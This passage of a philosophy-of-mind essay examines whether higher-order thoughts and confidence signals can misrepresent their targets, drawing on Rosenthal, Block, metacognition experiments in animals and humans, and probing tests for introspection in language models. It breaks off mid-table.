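Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and mental appearance*, makes a related point against Coleman. A person is aware of having a sensation of red only if the higher-order content represents the state as being of that type, so quotation can't do away with representation. Rosenthal also doubts that anyone can explain mental quotation. Standard accounts treat a quotation that mentions a word as a single unit in which the word plays no semantic role. Direct speech both refers to words and exhibits them, but it is unclear how. If the sensory quality inside the higher-order state is a copy, something has to ensure that it matches the original. If it is the original, we need to know how one quality can belong to two states.

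Self-representational theories, of which Uriah Kriegel's is the best known, hold that a conscious state represents both the world and itself. Rosenthal points out that such a state could still misdescribe itself, since it could have the quality of a sensation of red together with the content that one has a sensation of green. Picciuto argues that the mechanism Kriegel suggests also allows this kind of error. The brain may bind the colour, shape and motion of a tennis ball by making the relevant neurons fire nearly in unison, and Kriegel suggests that it binds first-order and higher-order contents in a similar way. But firing in unison could just as easily bind a state that represents a circle to a content that describes it as representing a square. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to distinct properties as well as distinct states. Self-representation does rule out a missing target,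 because the state represents itself.

Rosenthal thinks people sometimes misdescribe their own sensations. Some dental patients report pain from the drill even though an anaesthetic has taken effect or the relevant nerve is gone. When the dentist explains that they are probably feeling vibration combined with fear, they no longer experience the drilling as pain, but they still remember the earlier sensation as painful. Picciuto accepts that we mistake tickles for pains while we wait for the drill, but thinks the mistake occurs when the brain classifies the first-order state, before that state becomes conscious. The patients' reports are consistent with both accounts.

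Another of Rosenthal's examples is less convincing. People find a pain more intense when they think someone inflicted it on purpose. Rosenthal reasons that identical stimuli presumably produce identical pains, so awareness must misrepresent one of them. But a belief about someone's intentions might well change the pain itself.

### Misdescribed targets and absent ones

This possibility of error is central to a long dispute about consciousness. According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that they are in it. The thought must not seem to the person to come from inference, and it is usually not conscious itself. In Coleman's example, a footballer's injury causes a pain that the player doesn't feel until the match is over. On Rosenthal's theory, the pain becomes conscious because the player now has a thought that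 represents it.

The thought can go wrong in two ways. Suppose someone's visual system represents a red London bus, and the person has a higher-order thought that they are seeing a blue one. The thought misdescribes a state that exists. Now suppose that there is no visual state of a bus at all, but the person has the thought anyway. This is a targetless higher-order state. (A language model's report of a choice it never made would be similar, if the report is about an internal state in the first place.)

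Rosenthal has called the distinction between misdescribing a state and describing one that doesn't exist "in an important way arbitrary". Berger explains why in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*. If a thought represents a state that doesn't exist, we can probably find another state that it could count as misrepresenting, perhaps very badly. We can also treat any thought that misrepresents a state as representing a different state that doesn't exist. For example, someone who has a tickle but thinks they have a headache may be misdescribing the tickle or describing a headache that isn't there.

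Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, objects that the cases of an absent target and a misdescribed one involve different numbers of states. When the target is absent, the higher-order thought may be the person's only relevant state, and on Rosenthal's theory that thought is not conscious unless a further thought is about it. The person might then have no conscious state at all, even though it seems to them that they do. That can't happen when a misdescribed target exists and is conscious. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle what the thought is about. In the tickle case, we can agree that a tickle exists and still ask whether the headache thought is about it.

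To answer that, we need something other than the description to select the target. A gauge stuck at half is wrong about the tank in its own car, even if the next car's tank is half full, because its function ties it to its own car's tank, however inaccurate the reading. Similarly, if a causal link or a function ties a higher-order thought to a particular state, there is a fact about whether the thought misdescribes that state. If only the description selects the target, there may be no such fact in extreme cases, and Rosenthal's word "arbitrary" seems fair.

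Rosenthal also has another way to treat the cases alike. The content of a higher-order thought is that *I* am in a certain state, so its object is the thinker, who exists. The thought attributes to the thinker the property of being in that state. Just as a person can be aware of a green table as brown, they can be aware of themselves as seeing a red bus when they aren't. On this reading, a thought whose target is absent and a thought that misdescribes its target both attribute to the thinker a property the thinker lacks. Similarly, when a fuel gauge reads half full and the tank is empty, there is no fuel for the reading to misrepresent, but there is a tank, and the reading misrepresents that.

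### Block's argument and the replies

Karen Neander raised the best-known version of the objection in 1998. In higher-order theories, a first-order state supplies the sensory quality, and a higher-order state makes the person aware of it. Suppose someone has a sensation of red but a higher-order thought that they have a sensation of green. If they experience red, the thought seems to contribute nothing, and if they experience green, the sensation seems to contribute nothing.

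Rosenthal answers that the experience is of green, because the thought determines how things seem. He points out that the sensation can still have effects, for example by priming later responses and changing reaction times, whether or not it is conscious. But Raymont takes up another of Neander's worries. The theory starts from the idea that a conscious state is one that we are conscious of, and that idea loses its point if being conscious of a tickle can consist in taking it for a headache.

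Ned Block turned the case of the missing target into a charge of incoherence in 2011. As Coleman reports it, the argument starts from two claims that Rosenthal accepts:

1. Having an appropriate higher-order thought is sufficient for having a conscious state.
2. A state is conscious only if it is the object of an appropriate higher-order thought.
3. Suppose that someone has such a thought, that its target does not exist, and that no further thought is about it.
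4. By the first claim, the person has a conscious state.
5. By the second, that state must be the object of a higher-order thought.
6. The target doesn't exist, and the thought itself is not the object of any thought, so no existing state qualifies.

One way out is to give up the first claim, as Jonah Wilberg did in 2010. As Berger explains, Wilberg holds that a person with a targetless thought only seems to be in a conscious state, and that an existing state is conscious only in the respects that the thought represents roughly correctly. If someone misrepresents their perception of a red apple as a perception of a green one, they consciously see an apple but not its colour. Berger objects that this breaks the connection between consciousness and what people sincerely report.

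Rosenthal keeps both claims and denies that the conscious state has to exist. On his view, "being in a conscious state" means only that the thought represents the person as being in a certain state. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, compare this with saying that an unwritten letter was a letter of complaint. They add that some readers find the idea perfectly sensible and others unacceptable.

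Raymont objects that a person who seems to have a headache will take an aspirin, and a non-existent headache can't make anyone do that. Rosenthal replies that the higher-order thought produces the effects instead. Raymont asks why the thought isn't itself a headache, if it feels like one to the person and has the same effects. The objection matters for aboutness as well as consciousness. On theories where a state's content depends on what it does, the more a supposed description takes over the role of the thing it describes, the weaker the case for calling it a false description.

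Weisberg (2011) accepts Block's accusation of "abusing the notion of what-it's-like-ness", but argues that the higher-order approach explains the sense of the phrase that matters. On this reply, the incoherence arises only for those who adopt Block's notion. Berger proposes that consciousness is a property of people, not of their states, so a higher-order thought with no target state still makes someone aware, though inaccurately, of something that exists: themselves. Gottlieb (2020), in *On ambitious higher-order theories of consciousness*, develops this by distinguishing two principles. The first is that a conscious state is one that its subject is aware of, which requires the state to exist. The second is that a person is in a conscious state when they are aware of *themselves as* being in some state, which requires only that the person exist.

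Lau and Brown go further and identify conscious experience with the higher-order state itself. They also argue that there may be real cases in which its target, the first-order state it represents, is missing or inadequate. They place first-order visual representations in the early visual areas of the brain and higher-order ones mainly in the prefrontal cortex. In a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with damage to the primary visual cortex describe vivid hallucinations while lucid and aware that something is wrong with their vision. If first-order states depend on feedback to that area, as Block is inclined to think, these people have the experience without the first-order state. The evidence is limited because none of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex, and Lau and Brown prefer to locate first-order states in other visual areas. On that view, the patients' targets may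 well be present.

Their second case comes from experiments by Dobromir Rahnev, Brian Maniscalco and colleagues on faint striped patterns called gratings. The experimenters used stronger patterns where people were not paying attention, so that the quality of the visual signal was equal in both places. The measure of quality was

d′ = (average signal with a grating − average signal without one) / standard deviation of the signal

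People still reported seeing a grating more often in the unattended place, whether or not one was present. In a separate task they gave higher visibility ratings there, although they were no better at judging which way the grating tilted.

The proposed explanation is that attention makes the signal steadier, but the brain applies the same threshold in both places. Suppose the attended signal averages 1 with a grating and 0 without, with a standard deviation of 1. The unattended signal averages 2 with a grating and 0 without, with a standard deviation of 2. Both have a d′ of 1. If the signals are normally distributed and the threshold is 1.5, people will detect about 31 per cent of attended gratings and 60 per cent of unattended ones. Their false alarm rate will be about 7 per cent with attention and 23 per cent without it.

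Lau and Brown count the threshold as higher-order because the brain must take account of how its own signals vary to set it. This may not follow, since a threshold could shift in response to past noise without anything representing the noise, just as the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined could detect tampering without describing it. The experiments are good evidence that people can report seeing more clearly than the underlying signal warrants. But these reports can be false descriptions of the signal only if they describe it at all.

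### Which views let content outlast its target?

The opponents in this dispute agree on much that matters for aboutness. Rosenthal, Weisberg, Berger, and Lau and Brown all hold that a higher-order thought keeps its content when its target is missing. Wilberg denies that the person is then in a conscious state, but agrees that it will seem to them that they are seeing a red apple, because that is what the thought represents. Block's objection relies on the same assumption. If the thought lost its content along with its target, it would not be an appropriate higher-order thought, and the first claim would not apply to it.

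Coleman allows this for Rosenthal's kind of thought while denying that such a thought makes us aware of its target. Imagine a purple painting in a gallery, with a camera and a projector that cast a perfect three-dimensional image of the painting over it. Thieves take the canvas overnight, and the gallery continues to project the recorded image. A visitor who comes on both days notices no difference. She can't be seeing the painting on the second day, and since she sees the same projection on both days, Coleman concludes that she didn't see it on the first day either. Yet on the first day the projection represented the painting accurately and reliably. If something doesn't change when we remove its object, this may show that it never put anyone in direct contact with the object, but not that it never represented the object.

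On the quotational theories, the higher-order state cannot outlast its target. In Coleman's version, an empty frame is not a thought, just as an empty pair of quotation marks is not a sentence. Raymont, who favours self-representing states, also rules out an absent target. On these views, removing a first-order state must destroy or at least change any higher-order signal that contains it. A signal that stays exactly the same after the removal can't have contained the state, although it may still have been about it.

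The other side's confidence that content can survive rests largely on a comparison with ordinary thoughts. People can think about Santa Claus and unicorns, so it seems they should also be able to think about sensations they aren't having. The comparison works because thoughts are built from concepts that have other uses. Someone who falsely thinks they are in pain has a concept of pain, which they also apply to other people and to their own past. An internal signal in a brain or neural network may have no such parts. If it remains after its supposed target has gone, we can't assume that it keeps its content as a thought about Santa does. We would have to find another source for that content, such as the signal's training history or how the rest of the system uses it.

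## What makes an error an error about an internal state and not about the world?

Even if a signal's training history or use gives it content, that content may be about the world. A false reading is then an error about the world, not about the mind or machine that produced it. The word "confidence" is especially ambiguous because people use it both for how likely an answer is to be right and for how sure someone is of the answer.

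When a language model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?", an internal confidence signal might read high. That reading could mean that the answer is right, that the model's retrieval was strong, or that the question is familiar. If it means that the answer is right, a false reading is an error about which city is the capital. The error is about the model's retrieval only if the reading means something like "retrieval was strong".

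Strong retrieval usually goes with right answers, but not always. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a model could learn this error from its training text and retrieve it strongly. Another model might retrieve almost nothing and guess Canberra by luck. The table shows whether a high reading would be correct in each case.

| Retrieval | Answer | If high means "the answer is right" | If high means "my retrieval was strong" | If high means "the question is familiar" |
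|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Canberra (right) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Strong | Sydney (wrong) | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Weak | Canberra (right) | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Weak | Sydney (wrong) | Error | Error | Correct |

When someone is asked for the capital of Australia, "the answer is right" and "my retrieval was strong" are usually both true or both false. They differ only when the person strongly retrieves the wrong answer, "Sydney", or retrieves "Canberra" weakly and gets it right by luck. If retrieval strength and correctness agree on 900 of 1,000 such questions, only the other 100 can help tell which claim a signal represents, and an average over the whole set will mostly reflect the 900.

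The familiarity column contains no errors because every row uses the same question, which people often ask. To find a case where a familiarity signal is wrong, we could ask for the same fact in unusual words, such as "Which city do Australian senators fly to for a vote?" The model may retrieve "Canberra" strongly and answer correctly. A high reading would then be false only if it meant that the question was familiar.

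The table doesn't show which content a signal has. If the signal is high for the strongly retrieved "Sydney" and low for the lucky "Canberra", it follows retrieval. But it could still be about whether the answer is right, with retrieval serving only as evidence. In the same way, someone who judges a film by its poster has an opinion about the film.

"The answer is right" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Canberra is the capital, which is purely about Australia, or that the answer the model gave is correct. If the model's internal state favours Canberra but it mistakenly writes "Sydney", a high reading is true on the first meaning and false on the second. On Shea's criterion, a signal with the second meaning is a metarepresentation, because whether an answer is correct depends on its content. But the signal is still not about how strongly the model retrieved anything.

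### Above another process, or about it?

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar ambiguity in animals. In a typical experiment, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. A correct choice earns a reward and a wrong one leads to a time-out, but the monkey can also choose a symbol that skips to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the judgement gets harder. J. David Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

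Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, offer a simpler explanation. When two lines are nearly equal, the monkey expects that neither choice is likely to earn a reward, so it prefers to skip. Its uncertainty affects what it does, but the monkey need not represent that uncertainty. The thought "the left-hand line is longer" is about the lines, even if the monkey holds it weakly. To represent its uncertainty, the monkey would need a thought about itself, such as "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer."

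Carruthers and Williams think the other interpretation gains some of its appeal from a confusion between being *above* a process and being *about* it. For example, the brain has a system that monitors perceptions and memories outside the focus of attention, and competes for attention when one of them seems relevant. This system is above those perceptions in the sense that it helps control what happens to them. But it assesses the relevance of the things perceived, and nobody regards it as a form of self-knowledge.

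In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers applies the same reasoning to experiments in which animals can decline a memory test. A person might explain their strategy as "If I could recall what was on the screen, I took the test." But a monkey, or the person, could follow a rule that doesn't mention recall, such as "Take the test only if a certain picture was on the screen." Applying this rule requires a memory image, but the rule is about the screen, so if the image is wrong, the resulting error is about what was on the screen.

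Some evidence supports the risk explanation. Capuchin monkeys, unlike macaques, did not use the skip symbol sensibly in early experiments. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might care less about risk. When experimenters offered six choices instead of two, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50 per cent to under 20 per cent, the capuchins began to skip adaptively. This fits the suggestion, although a lower chance of guessing correctly might also give an animal aware of its uncertainty more reason to act on it.

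Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in people. They gave autistic and non-autistic adults a skipping task modelled on the animal experiments, and also asked for explicit confidence judgements. Carruthers had predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still skip adaptively but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams report that performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults skipped as well as the others but were worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the skipping task does not measure metacognition, but allow that implicit and explicit metacognition might be separate abilities. The evidence is weaker if the skipping task does not measure individual differences reliably, since a noisy measure could hide both a correlation and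 a difference between groups.

### Can monitoring do without representation?

The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) argues that animals and young children can monitor their mental states without representing them as mental states. On her view, they can pursue informational goals, such as remembering where something is, and reliably monitor how well they are doing. Proust calls this kind of monitoring procedural metacognition. A feeling of knowing, for example, might lead someone to keep searching their memory for a name when they would otherwise give up.

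In earlier work Proust compared such feelings to traffic lights, which stop traffic or let it through without reporting anything. A traffic light stuck on green may cause an accident, but it is not wrong about the traffic, whereas a fuel gauge stuck at half is wrong about the tank. So if a feeling of knowing is like a traffic light, it can mislead someone into a fruitless search without being false about their memory.

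Carruthers and Williams see less room for compromise because they think a process that represents no mental state in any way is not metacognition in the sense that psychologists use for people. They accept that metacognition might not require concepts. It might resemble perception, which still represents things such as colours. Or it might be like thinking "That could be dangerous" about a shadowy shape in the forest that is in fact a bear, which is still a thought about the bear.

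Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, agrees with Proust that such feelings don't require mental concepts, but argues that they can have correctness conditions. His example is a feeling of reliability that accompanies many inferences. He describes a gloomy character who lacks it. Whenever this character thinks "I'm having so much fun", he finds himself concluding "but there's so much suffering in the world". The second thought arises because of the first, but doesn't seem to him to follow from it.

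Shea's case rests on what the feeling probably does. It affects how confident people are in a conclusion and whether they stop to deliberate, and it is adjusted by experience of inferences that go well or badly. If people rely on the feeling because it correlates with reliability, its content is plausibly something like "this transition is reliable", where a reliable transition is one whose conclusion is likely to be correct if its premises are. The feeling can have this content even if the person doesn't understand reliability or how the feeling correlates with it.

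This content also determines where the errors lie. Suppose someone reasons that a country's capital is always its largest city, that Sydney is the largest city in Australia, and that Sydney is therefore the capital. The inference is valid, so a feeling of reliability would be correct even though the conclusion is false. If someone else reaches "Canberra" by a terrible argument that feels sound, the feeling is wrong even though the conclusion is true. Like the strongly retrieved "Sydney" and the lucky "Canberra", these cases show that a person can be wrong about their own thinking without being wrong about Australia, or the reverse.

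### What the prediction error is wrong about

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea makes a more detailed argument of this kind about dopamine neurons. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned that a cue preceded a squirt of juice by about a second. After this training, the neurons responded to the cue but not to the juice that followed, so their signal does not simply register reward.

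In the simplest learning models, the signal δ is the reward received, r, minus the expected reward, V, and the system uses it to adjust the expectation:

δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

where α sets how quickly the system learns. On Shea's reading, the signal has an imperative content as well as a descriptive one: revise the expectation up or down in proportion to the difference.

A content about the monkey's expectation explains why the signal helps the monkey learn, and it does so better than a content about only the world, such as "this is more juice than usual", which a sceptic might prefer. Suppose that a lever delivers five drops on average, but a monkey that has only just begun to learn expects two. It presses the lever and gets three, so δ is +1. The signal is false if it means "this is more than the lever usually gives", but true if it means that the reward exceeded the expectation by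 one drop. On the second reading it also has the right effect, because the expectation was too low and the signal raises it.

We still need to specify which fact about the expectation the signal represents. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes it as indicating that an estimate is inaccurate. Taken literally, that is a different content from Shea's. Suppose a monkey has correctly learned that a lever gives five drops on average, and this time it gets three. The signal is then −2, which is the correct difference between the feedback and the expectation. But if the signal means that the estimate is inaccurate, it is false, because the monkey's estimate of the average was right.

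Shea's argument has an advantage over arguments about skipping. A monkey can skip a difficult trial because of what it expects to happen in the world, but the prediction error changes the expectation itself, and whether that change is good depends on what the expectation was. Someone who shares Proust's view of feelings could still treat the prediction error as a control signal with no correctness condition. To answer that objection, Shea must rely on a theory of content in which using a signal this way is enough to make it a representation.

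### Understanding error and being in error

Some researchers set a much higher standard for metarepresentation. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, discussing whether chimpanzees attribute beliefs to others, pointed out that true beliefs make a poor test. If someone is going to look for food where it is, an observer can predict this from the food's location without considering what the person believes. If the person has a false belief about where the food is, the food's location and the person's belief lead to different predictions.

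Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into an experiment with children in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Three-year-olds typically choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now, while older children increasingly choose the one where Maxi left it. Perner later argued that metarepresentation requires understanding a representation *as* a representation, which includes understanding that it can be wrong.

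To pass the false-belief test, a child has to understand that Maxi's belief can be false. The requirement on a higher-order signal is different, because the signal itself must be able to misrepresent an internal state. On Shea's account, the firing of dopamine neurons can be false about an expectation without the neurons having any understanding of expectations.

A three-year-old who fails the false-belief test by saying that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the new cupboard seems to be wrong about a belief without understanding that beliefs can be wrong. Perner could reply that the child isn't attributing a belief to Maxi, but only telling us where the chocolate is. The answer would then be true of the chocolate and not about Maxi's mind. So we would have to settle what the child's answer is about before we could call it a mistake about a belief, just as we do with confidence.

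Passing or failing a false-belief test therefore doesn't show whether any of a system's signals are about its own states. For example, a language model that answers every question about Maxi correctly may still have a confidence signal that is only about Australia.

### Detecting one's own errors

People often realise that they have made a mistake almost as soon as they have made it, which might seem to require a signal about their own decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, show that it depends on how the system computes confidence. They consider someone who has to say whether a stimulus is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). Noisy evidence produces an internal value, X_act, and the person's answer, a, is "right" if this value is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer matches the stimulus:

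z = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

Here X_conf is the internal value that the system uses to judge its confidence. The models differ in how X_conf relates to X_act. (Fleming and Daw call two of them "first-order" and "second-order", but these names describe ways of computing confidence and do not settle what confidence is about.)

In the first-order model the two values are identical. If the evidence varies around d with standard deviation σ, and left and right are equally likely beforehand, then

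z = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X_act| / σ²))

This can never fall below 0.5. Any evidence that made "left" seem more likely to the person would also have made them answer "left". They can have low confidence, but they can't think they have probably made an error.

In the postdecisional model, the system keeps receiving evidence after it answers. Suppose σ is 1 and the first value is 0.3, so the person answers "right" with about 65 per cent confidence. If a second, equally noisy sample is −1.1, confidence in the answer falls to about 17 per cent. The person now thinks the answer was probably wrong, but only because they have learned more about the stimulus. So error detection alone doesn't show that a system represents the state behind its decision.

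In the second-order model, the decision and the confidence judgement rest on separate but correlated evidence. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's answer. Suppose you and a friend both glimpse the stimulus, and your friend answers "left". To estimate whether your friend is right, you would combine the answer with your own glimpse, allowing for how good your friend's eyesight is and how similar your views were. According to the model, people judge their own answers in the same way.

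An answer can therefore be evidence. Suppose your glimpse was completely ambiguous, so X_conf is 0, and the noise in each person's evidence has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in your friend's view is independent of yours, your confidence in your friend's answer should be 84 per cent, because that is how often your friend is right. If the correlation is 0.6, your confidence should be about 69 per cent, since whatever made your view ambiguous probably affected your friend's too. If the correlation is perfect, your confidence should be 50 per cent, and the model becomes the first-order one.

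The second-order model therefore predicts that giving an answer should affect confidence even when no new evidence about the stimulus arrives. When people rate their confidence after answering rather than before, it should be lower overall and should better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment with anagrams by Siedlecka and colleagues, ratings after the decision did distinguish right from wrong answers better, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two further experiments, both of which found the improvement, though only one found the drop. Confidence also tends to rise with the strength of the stimulus when people are right and to fall when they are wrong, but Fleming and Daw show that all three models can produce this pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

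If a confidence signal represents how strong retrieval was, it should ideally match that strength exactly. An exact match is a poor choice if the signal represents whether the answer is right, because it will repeat any errors in the retrieval. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the system detects more of its errors when the evidence for confidence is precise and not too closely correlated with the evidence for the decision. A signal that differs from retrieval strength when retrieval is misleading may therefore be a good indicator of whether the answer is right.

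In the second-order model, confidence can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with the evidence about the stimulus, because confidence also depends on an estimate of how noisy the system's own decisions are. If the true standard deviation of that noise is 1.5 but the system treats it as 1, then with an ambiguous glimpse and independent noise, confidence will be 84 per cent when it should be about 75 per cent. This looks much more like an error about the system itself, since more information about the current stimulus would not correct the estimate of the noise. But, as with the visual threshold that Lau and Brown discuss, it is an error about the noise only if the system represents the noise.

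### Why covariation with a hidden state is not enough

A language model's reports raise the same problem, except that researchers can inspect every activation. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which they call privileged access. Second, it must come from a state that is about a first-order representation.

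A report can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose we ask a model whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel. It might silently work out the answer and check the first letter. An outsider who had only the question could not do this, so the model has privileged access. But it has only examined an ordinary answer, without representing the process that produced it.

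A report can also draw on stored facts about the model. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues discuss, Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between, for example, two flats or two refrigerators, using randomly chosen weights for their features. The training data did not include the weights, but the models' reports of how heavily they weighed each feature correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training may have changed what the models know about their own preferences. A report based on such knowledge could be false about the model, but its accuracy would depend on a lasting disposition and not on the state behind a particular choice.

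Singh and colleagues' main argument is that covarying with a first-order representation is not enough to make a state about that representation. In their example, a rule announces tampering when the norm, or overall size, of an activation vector is large. The feature behind the announcement might mean "someone has altered my activations" or "my activations are unusually large", or it might be a trigger with no content. If tampering always enlarges the vector and nothing else does, all three possibilities predict the same reports.

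They suggest three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case without settling it. The most straightforward comes from separating the proposed content from the cue. Researchers could enlarge the vector without tampering, for example by finding an unusual text that does so, and could tamper with it without changing its size. If the feature follows size in both cases, it probably detects size, or at best detects tampering through a poor cue. Singh and colleagues make a related comparison between unusual prompts and altered activations, but they acknowledge that a model might tell these apart without metarepresentation.

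How the feature generalises is also evidence of what it means. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many sorts of abnormality, including ones whose individual activations have little in common. If it means something narrower, such as that one layer has a certain property, it should respond narrowly. Researchers therefore need to specify the proposed meaning before they test it, because otherwise they could find one to fit almost any pattern of responses.

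The remaining kind of evidence is how the rest of the model uses the feature, for instance to hedge or to control its processing. Hedging alone proves little, for the same reason that skipping a hard trial proves little. A model could hedge about Canberra because it assigns a low probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia. A better test would be whether a signal of faulty retrieval also makes the model less sure of other answers that it retrieved in the same way. If the model doubts its retrieval, it could have a reason to doubt that Paris is the capital of France as well, which it would not have if it only doubted that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

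## How can a false signal be told from an unrelated one?

Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads half when the tank is empty. If a mechanic moves the needle to empty, the driver will stop for petrol and avoid a breakdown. Moving the hands of the dashboard clock wouldn't help, because drivers don't use the clock to decide when to refuel. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns a similar idea into a test for neural networks. Roughly, an activation misrepresents something if changing it to match the truth would make the network do better. Harding's test is for activations that describe the text a model is reading, so it needs some changes before we can apply it to a signal about the model's own states.

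### Three criteria for representing a property

Harding's example is BERT, an early language model, after further training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess this, we need to know what it would be for activations inside BERT to represent a word's part of speech. Harding proposes three criteria:

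1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

Researchers can test the first criterion by training a probe on some inputs and checking that it predicts the property on others. This tests a pattern across many activations, whereas an error occurs in a single activation. But a single activation can mean "verb" only if similar activations usually accompany verbs and the rest of the network treats them accordingly. Without that pattern, the activation doesn't indicate anything about parts of speech, so it can't misrepresent them. Harding therefore counts a state with no information about a property as failing to represent it, not as misrepresenting it.

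Whether a signal is found to carry information about a state can depend on which runs are examined. A gauge's readings carry information about the tank only until the gauge jams. Similarly, an ablation may break the link between a signal and a state in every run that researchers alter, so they should test for information in the runs they left intact.

### How the correction test works

To test the other two criteria, Harding defines several ways of changing an activation h. Let a(h) be the activation after the change, and let g_Z(h) be the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of a property Z. The definitions use entropy, H, which measures how undecided the probe is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

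ablate: H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))

control: D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every other property Y

modify: D(q ‖ g_Z(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g_Z(h))

correct: the same as modify, with q equal to the true probabilities

Ablating makes the probe's prediction about Z less certain, modifying moves the prediction towards some chosen answer q, and correcting moves it towards the truth. Each change must also leave the activation's other information roughly as it was, which is the control condition. Ideally, these conditions hold for every successful probe that might resemble the way the rest of the network reads the activation.

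Suppose a probe gives "waltzes" a 90 per cent chance of being a verb and a 10 per cent chance of being a noun, when it is in fact a noun. The prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits and diverges from the truth by 3.32 bits. An ablation that made the two options equally likely would raise the entropy to 1 bit. A correction that raised the noun's chance to 80 per cent would cut the divergence to 0.32 bits.

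The network uses the information if ablating it makes the output worse "in an expected way", and the activation misrepresents the property if correcting the activation makes the output better in an expected way. For example, if BERT's mistake was about "waltzes", the correction should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

The phrase "in an expected way" matters because almost any interference can change a network's performance. In an example Harding borrows from a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If researchers ablate the information that the subject is singular, the model should give "is" and "are" about equal probability. If it switches to "was" instead, it may do worse at the task, but this is no evidence that the activation represented grammatical number.

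Nobody can check every possible probe or every other property, so real experiments only approximate these definitions. One method Harding suggests is to adjust the activation in small steps until a probe for the property reads correctly, while penalizing any change in the readings of probes for other properties. Researchers can also compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size. If no change can separate two properties, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

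### Applying the test to a signal about an internal state

For a higher-order signal, the truth that researchers correct towards is a feature of another state in the same run, so they have to measure that feature as well as the signal. The test might go as follows:

1. Choose a feature of the first-order state, such as the strength of a retrieval, and find a way to measure it without using the signal.
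2. In intact runs, check that the signal carries information about this feature, especially where it comes apart from rivals such as whether the answer is right.
3. Find something the model does better when the signal matches the feature, and show that ablating the signal makes it do worse.
4. Find runs in which the signal and the feature disagree. Correct the signal, and leave the first-order state alone.
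5. Check whether the model does better in the way predicted. In runs where the signal was already correct, make it incorrect and check whether the model does worse.

The third step is harder than it looks because most tasks reward right answers, which makes signals about Australia as useful to a model as signals about its own retrieval. We need a task in which success depends on retrieval strength, regardless of the truth.

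One possibility is a task that rewards consistency. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and has to give the same answers in a later session, whether or not they are right. It loses 10 points each time it changes an answer, but it can give up 3 points to save a note of an answer, which prevents a change. Without a note, it repeats strongly retrieved answers 90 per cent of the time and weakly retrieved ones 40 per cent of the time, so it loses an average of 1 point for a strong retrieval and 6 for a weak one. The model saves a note only when an internal signal is low. All the numbers here are invented.

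| Retrieval | Signal | Questions | Average cost | Average cost after correcting the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 540 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong | Low | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Weak | Low | 360 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak | High | 40 | 6 | 3 |

The model loses 2,040 points in all. If researchers ablate the signal so that the model saves notes for a random half of the questions, it loses about 3,000, so it was using the signal. If they correct the 100 mismatches, it loses only 1,800.

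Suppose the model strongly retrieves the wrong answer, "Sydney", and the signal is high. If the signal means "my retrieval was strong", it is already true. If it means "the answer is right", correcting it would make it low, and the model would lose 3 points by taking a note when it would have lost only 1 without it. In this task, the model therefore benefits from a signal corrected to match its retrieval, but can lose points if the signal is corrected to match the facts about Australia.

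An improvement after correction doesn't prove much by itself. Any switch that controlled the notes would save points if someone set it to the best position for every question, even if it had previously depended on the day of the week. There is better reason to think the signal in the example is about retrieval, because it already agreed with retrieval strength on 900 questions and the model was already saving points as a result. The case would be stronger if training had shaped the signal because of that benefit, as theories of function suggest.

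The control condition is also difficult, because a signal with only two values can't change what it indicates about retrieval without changing what it indicates about anything else. Researchers would have to look for questions that are equally familiar, and that the model is equally likely to answer correctly, but that differ in retrieval strength.

Harding points out that copying in a signal from another run, in which retrieval really was weak, makes the correction only if that signal was accurate in its original run, which is part of what we want to find out. Exchanging confidence activations between trials, as Kumaran and colleagues did, has the same limitation. It can show that a rating depends on an activation, but not that either trial's activation accurately represented the state behind the answer.

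### Why might a report survive the loss of its state?

If a model still reports 95 per cent confidence after researchers ablate the state behind "Canberra", the report has at least seven possible explanations, and each needs a different check.

| Explanation | Check |
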